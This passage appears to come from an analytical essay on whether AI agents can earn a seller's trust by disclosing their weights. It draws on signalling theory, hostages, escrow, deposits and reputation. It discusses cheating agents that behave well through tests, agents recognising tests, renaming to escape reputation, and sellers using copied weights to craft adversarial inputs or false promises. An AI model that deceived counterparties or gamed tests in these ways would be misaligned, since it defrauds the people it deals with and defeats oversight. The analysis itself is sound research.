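|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, and the stakes in the first round are half those in the second. If benign states cooperate at first and hostile ones defect, a benign state that cooperates expects to lose 0.2 in the first round and gain 0.4 in the second, for a total of 0.2. Defecting would earn it 0.1. A hostile state earns 0.2 by defecting at once and 0.1 by pretending to be benign, so it defects and reveals that it is hostile.

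With these payoffs and this level of trust, the first round works if its stakes are between 40% and 67% of the second's. If the stakes are lower, hostile states cooperate to exploit the other side later, and if they are higher, benign states are too frightened to cooperate. At only 5% trust, a workable range still exists, as Kydd's theory requires, but it narrows to between 10% and about 11%.

Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, benign players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much smaller than predicted, and benign pairs often failed to cooperate even in the best conditions. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, although the theory implies that the right stakes should overcome it.

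An agent can't easily take this gradual approach with a file of weights, because sending the file exposes it to every attack at once. The agent could instead start with a supervised test on a host's machine for a small order, and allow closer inspection as the orders grow. Each step would have to risk enough that a cheat would rather cheat now than wait, because a patient cheat will behave well through any number of tests if it gives up nothing by doing so.

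### Inspection without the sacrifice

If the evidence in the weights is what convinces the seller, a restricted inspection that shows the same evidence should convince it equally well. If the seller's test runs in secure hardware and the seller gets only the result, the agent no longer risks adversarial inputs or stripped copies. In the illustration, only the costs of prediction remain, which are 1 for the trustworthy agent and 12 for the cheat.

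The cheat now expects to be left with 14 − 12 = 2, so it risks the test. Under full disclosure, the shared loss of 3 from exposure would have deterred it. Exposure can therefore make disclosure more convincing when the test is imperfect, because a cheat bears that loss even if the test catches it.

The trustworthy agent gains 10 from being trusted and loses 1 to prediction, so it won't pay a fee above 9. At a fee of 9, a cheat still gains by disclosing unless the test catches more than 5 cheats in 14, or about 36%. If the test catches fewer, exposure that falls equally on both agents can't deter the cheat without also deterring the trustworthy agent. If the test catches every cheat, exposure adds nothing because the test is enough to deter them.

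The agent could also pay the fee as a refundable deposit, which would waste less. Suppose it deposits 3 and loses the deposit only if it fails the test. A cheat would fail six times in seven and lose about 2.6 on average, more than the 2 it hoped to gain. The trustworthy agent gets its deposit back and is left with 9, instead of the 6 it would have after exposing itself to attack. An agent that would have refused to send the file because it worries about stripped copies would now take part as well.

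This favours the view that the evidence, rather than the exposure, makes disclosure convincing. Kovařík and colleagues' trust game also supports this view, since Alice lends her money because a simulation shows her what the AI will do, and nobody in the game attacks the AI. These results are all theoretical, though. An experiment could test them by offering sellers two agents with the same test results, one of which had also handed over its weights, and checking whether sellers trusted that one more.

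Restricted inspection also makes a refusal more informative. If a test lowers a trustworthy agent's payoff by only 1, nearly all such agents will take it, and a seller can reasonably suspect one that won't. Refusing to hand over the whole file is much weaker evidence against an agent, because a well-meaning one might refuse in order to protect strangers.

Spence distinguished signals, which applicants can change, from indices such as age, which they can't. An agent's behaviour in a test resembles an index if the agent can't change that behaviour without changing itself. If the agent can recognise the test or prepare for it, its behaviour is closer to a signal, and the value of that behaviour as evidence depends on how hard it is to fake.

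### Weights as a hostage

Disclosed weights might also work as a hostage, something valuable that the recipient can harm if the agent breaks its word. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people in ancient times exchanged hostages, and sometimes exchanged spies so that each side would get reliable information about the other. Disclosed weights could serve either purpose, by giving the agent a reason to keep its word or by giving the recipient evidence about the agent.

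Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how hostages can support contracts. The ideal hostage is valuable to the person who gives it but worthless to the person who holds it. For example, a king who loves his two daughters equally does better to offer the plain one, because the other ruler is less likely to want to keep her.

By this standard, an agent's weights make a poor hostage. The seller can run a copy as a skilled buyer, practise against it before the next negotiation, or sell it to the agent's competitors. If the copy is worth 8 to the seller, the seller can gain that 8 whether or not the agent pays, so paying doesn't protect the agent. The seller also can't return the hostage, since nobody can check that it has deleted every copy.

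The agent also keeps its own weights after sending them. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how John Marshal, a baron in twelfth-century England, gave his son William to King Stephen as a hostage and then broke their agreement. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had another son, and the hammer and anvil to forge more. Stephen had overestimated what the hostage was worth to John, and he didn't carry out the threat. A seller could likewise overestimate what the disclosed weights are worth to an agent that can retrain itself or move to a different model.

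Weights would work better in escrow. The agent could send the seller encrypted weights and give the key to a third party, which would release it to the seller only if the agent failed to pay. The seller would then profit from the weights only after a breach, although it might be tempted to claim one falsely. It would also learn nothing about the agent's character from an encrypted file, so the arrangement would convince it only through the threat of release, and a deposit of money would do that more simply.

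An agent could also look for something to put at stake that it values but the other party can't use. Suppose its customers rely on an endorsement from a trade association, and the association will withdraw the endorsement if a seller proves that the agent didn't pay. Losing the endorsement would hurt the agent badly, but the seller can't spend it, copy it or use it to attack anyone.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

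Hostages are one kind of arrangement in which the sender loses something only if it breaks its word. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes how Schelling's ideas appealed to American officials after 1945, who had to convince other governments that the United States would fight for distant interests. Schelling proposed that a state tie its hands so that it couldn't easily back down.

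Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares tying hands with sinking costs, which means spending something up front that the state won't get back whatever happens. Mobilising troops is the usual example, though Slantchev argues that military moves also tie hands. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

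Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost by asking when the sender bears a cost and whether that cost depends on its later conduct. The table applies his four kinds to an agent that wants a seller's trust.

| When the agent pays | Whatever it does later | Depending on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | Sunk cost: spending money on an audit | Reducible cost: a deposit that it gets back if it pays its bill |
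| After the deal | Installment cost: attacks by anyone who has a copy of the weights | Tied hands: the seller gets the key to the weights only if the agent doesn't pay |

Most of the exposure from disclosed weights is an installment cost. Quek's example is a nuclear base abroad, which he estimates costs the United States about $260 million a year to maintain. The payments continue whether or not anyone challenges the country it protects. Similarly, attacks on a disclosed agent can continue for years, and paying the seller on time does not stop them.

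Quek also ran experiments on how convincing people found each kind of signal. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more convincing only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If sellers respond in the same way, a small exposure may not increase their trust in the agent, but a small deposit might.

Tying one's hands has a drawback. Suppose an agent has agreed to lose 50 if its payment doesn't arrive by Friday, and the goods turn out to be faulty. It must pay for them or lose the 50. An agent that had instead spent money on an audit could refuse to pay without further penalty.

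A cost that is the same for every agent can distinguish trustworthy agents from cheats if the trustworthy ones expect repeat business. Suppose a trustworthy agent will make three deals worth 10 each, while a cheat gets 14 once before the seller drops it. If exposure costs each of them 20, the trustworthy agent gains 10 overall and the cheat loses 6. Exposure alone could then convince a seller who never looked at the weights, provided the cheat can't return under a new identity.

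### Whether a copyable agent can bear a cost

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, doubt that language-model agents can meet conditions like this. They studied reputation, which also relies on an agent having something to lose. They listed eight things a reputation system needs, including a persistent identity, sensitivity to punishment and difficulty in starting again under a new identity, and they argue that language-model agents lack all three. An owner can swap the model, the instructions or the memory behind a name, and can copy or discard the agent with almost no effort. An agent whose weights don't change as it works may also learn nothing from a punishment.

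In the repeat-business example, a cheat that can change its name could take 14 from each of three sellers. The total of 42 would more than cover a shared cost of 20.

According to a condition cited by Hu and colleagues, people will cooperate to earn a good reputation only if q > c/b, where q is the chance that a potential partner knows someone's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit of receiving help. If c is 3 and b is 10, q must exceed 30%. If a change of name hides the past of four agents in five, q is at most 20%, and cooperation breaks down.

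An agent can escape a bad reputation by changing its name, but it can't escape exposure through its weights that way. The renamed agent and any copies of it are still vulnerable to every adversarial input that someone computed on those weights. To escape, it has to change the weights. Sellers who had seen the weights could also compare files and recognise an agent that had cheated before. This check would catch only careless cheats, since the rescaling trick that Rosati and colleagues used on attention layers changes the file without changing the model's behaviour. Sellers could also mistake an innocent agent for a cheat if both run the same published model.

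Exposure could still hurt trustworthy agents more than cheats. If attacks reduce an agent's payoff by 0.3 for each month it keeps using the disclosed weights, a trustworthy agent that trades for ten months loses 3, while a cheat that takes the goods and switches to another model after a month loses 0.3. Losses that build up monthly are largest for agents that intend to stay, which are the agents a seller would most like to deal with.

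Hu and colleagues' argument is stronger for some kinds of loss than others. They tie sensitivity to punishment to having a body that suffers, and an agent without one may not mind disgrace. But for a signal to work, the sender's choices only need to depend on what it could lose. An agent that reliably avoids options that would empty its bank account meets this requirement, whether or not it feels anything. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models' choices fit a consistent ranking of outcomes better, which is weak evidence that capable agents could meet the requirement too. If an owner tells the agent what to disclose, the owner makes the choice and bears any loss. The seller then learns something about the owner, who can't copy or replace themselves, and the seller can go to court if there is a dispute.

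Hu and colleagues conclude that people should constrain and monitor agents while they act instead of rating them afterwards. For a seller, this might mean releasing the goods only when payment arrives, in which case it would hardly matter whether the agent was trustworthy.

### Whether the agent can trust the recipient

How much the trustworthy agent expects to lose by disclosing its weights depends on what it expects the seller to do with the copy. The shared loss of 3 in the illustration could represent a 30% chance of an attack in which the agent would lose 10. If the agent thought an attack was 95% likely, it would expect to lose 9.5 from the attack and 1 from prediction. That total of 10.5 is more than the 10 it stands to gain, so it would not disclose its weights.

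If the seller would never attack, the cheat faces only the 12 from prediction and discloses after all. Leaving aside the worry about stripped copies, the trustworthy agent discloses and the cheat stays away only if the chance of an attack is between 20% and 90%. Exposure therefore makes disclosure convincing only when there is a real chance that the seller will attack.

A seller who attacked only agents that tried to cheat it would be better than either. The trustworthy agent would lose nothing to attacks and the cheat would lose 10. But an attack earns the seller the same money whether or not the agent deserved it, so it is easy to believe that the seller would attack a cheat and hard to believe that it would spare an honest agent. The seller needs some other reason to hold back, such as future business with the agent, a deposit that it would forfeit, or weights of its own that the agent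 has inspected. Exchanged weights restrain both sides only if neither can disable the other by attacking first.

An AI agent may find human promises especially hard to believe. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough note, gives several reasons. Developers routinely lie to their models during tests and choose the data that teaches the models about the world. Customers can pretend to be the developer. No law prevents anyone from defrauding an AI system.

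The draft proposes that a developer reserve a pair of markers for statements it guarantees are true. The developer would train its models to recognise the markers. It would also filter them out of customers' messages, log every use and publish a compliance report each quarter. Outside the markers, the developer could still invent test scenarios, but it would not make false offers of cooperation to a model that didn't know about the policy.

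A developer could use such markers to promise that it won't use a copy of the weights to attack the original, but the promise would be only as trustworthy as the developer's record of keeping it. Two exceptions also weaken the guarantee. False statements may appear between the markers in the text a model first trains on. The developer may also put false statements between the markers when testing models that must withstand any input, if it has taught those models not to rely on the markers.

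Forethought also suggests compensating AI systems for harm they suffer as a result of helping people, especially if someone deceived them. The developer would keep the weights of every model it had deployed so that it could compensate them later, unless they asked it not to. Here, a stored copy may benefit the AI. But the draft makes no firm commitment to compensate them, and says the developer would do so only if this didn't significantly harm its other interests.

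Disclosure also makes the recipient's promises harder to judge. A seller with a copy of the agent can privately test different wordings of a promise until the copy accepts one. The original may then accept the same wording, even if the promise is false. An agent that wants to limit what the seller can do with its weights should therefore agree on those limits, and get any deposit, before it sends the file.
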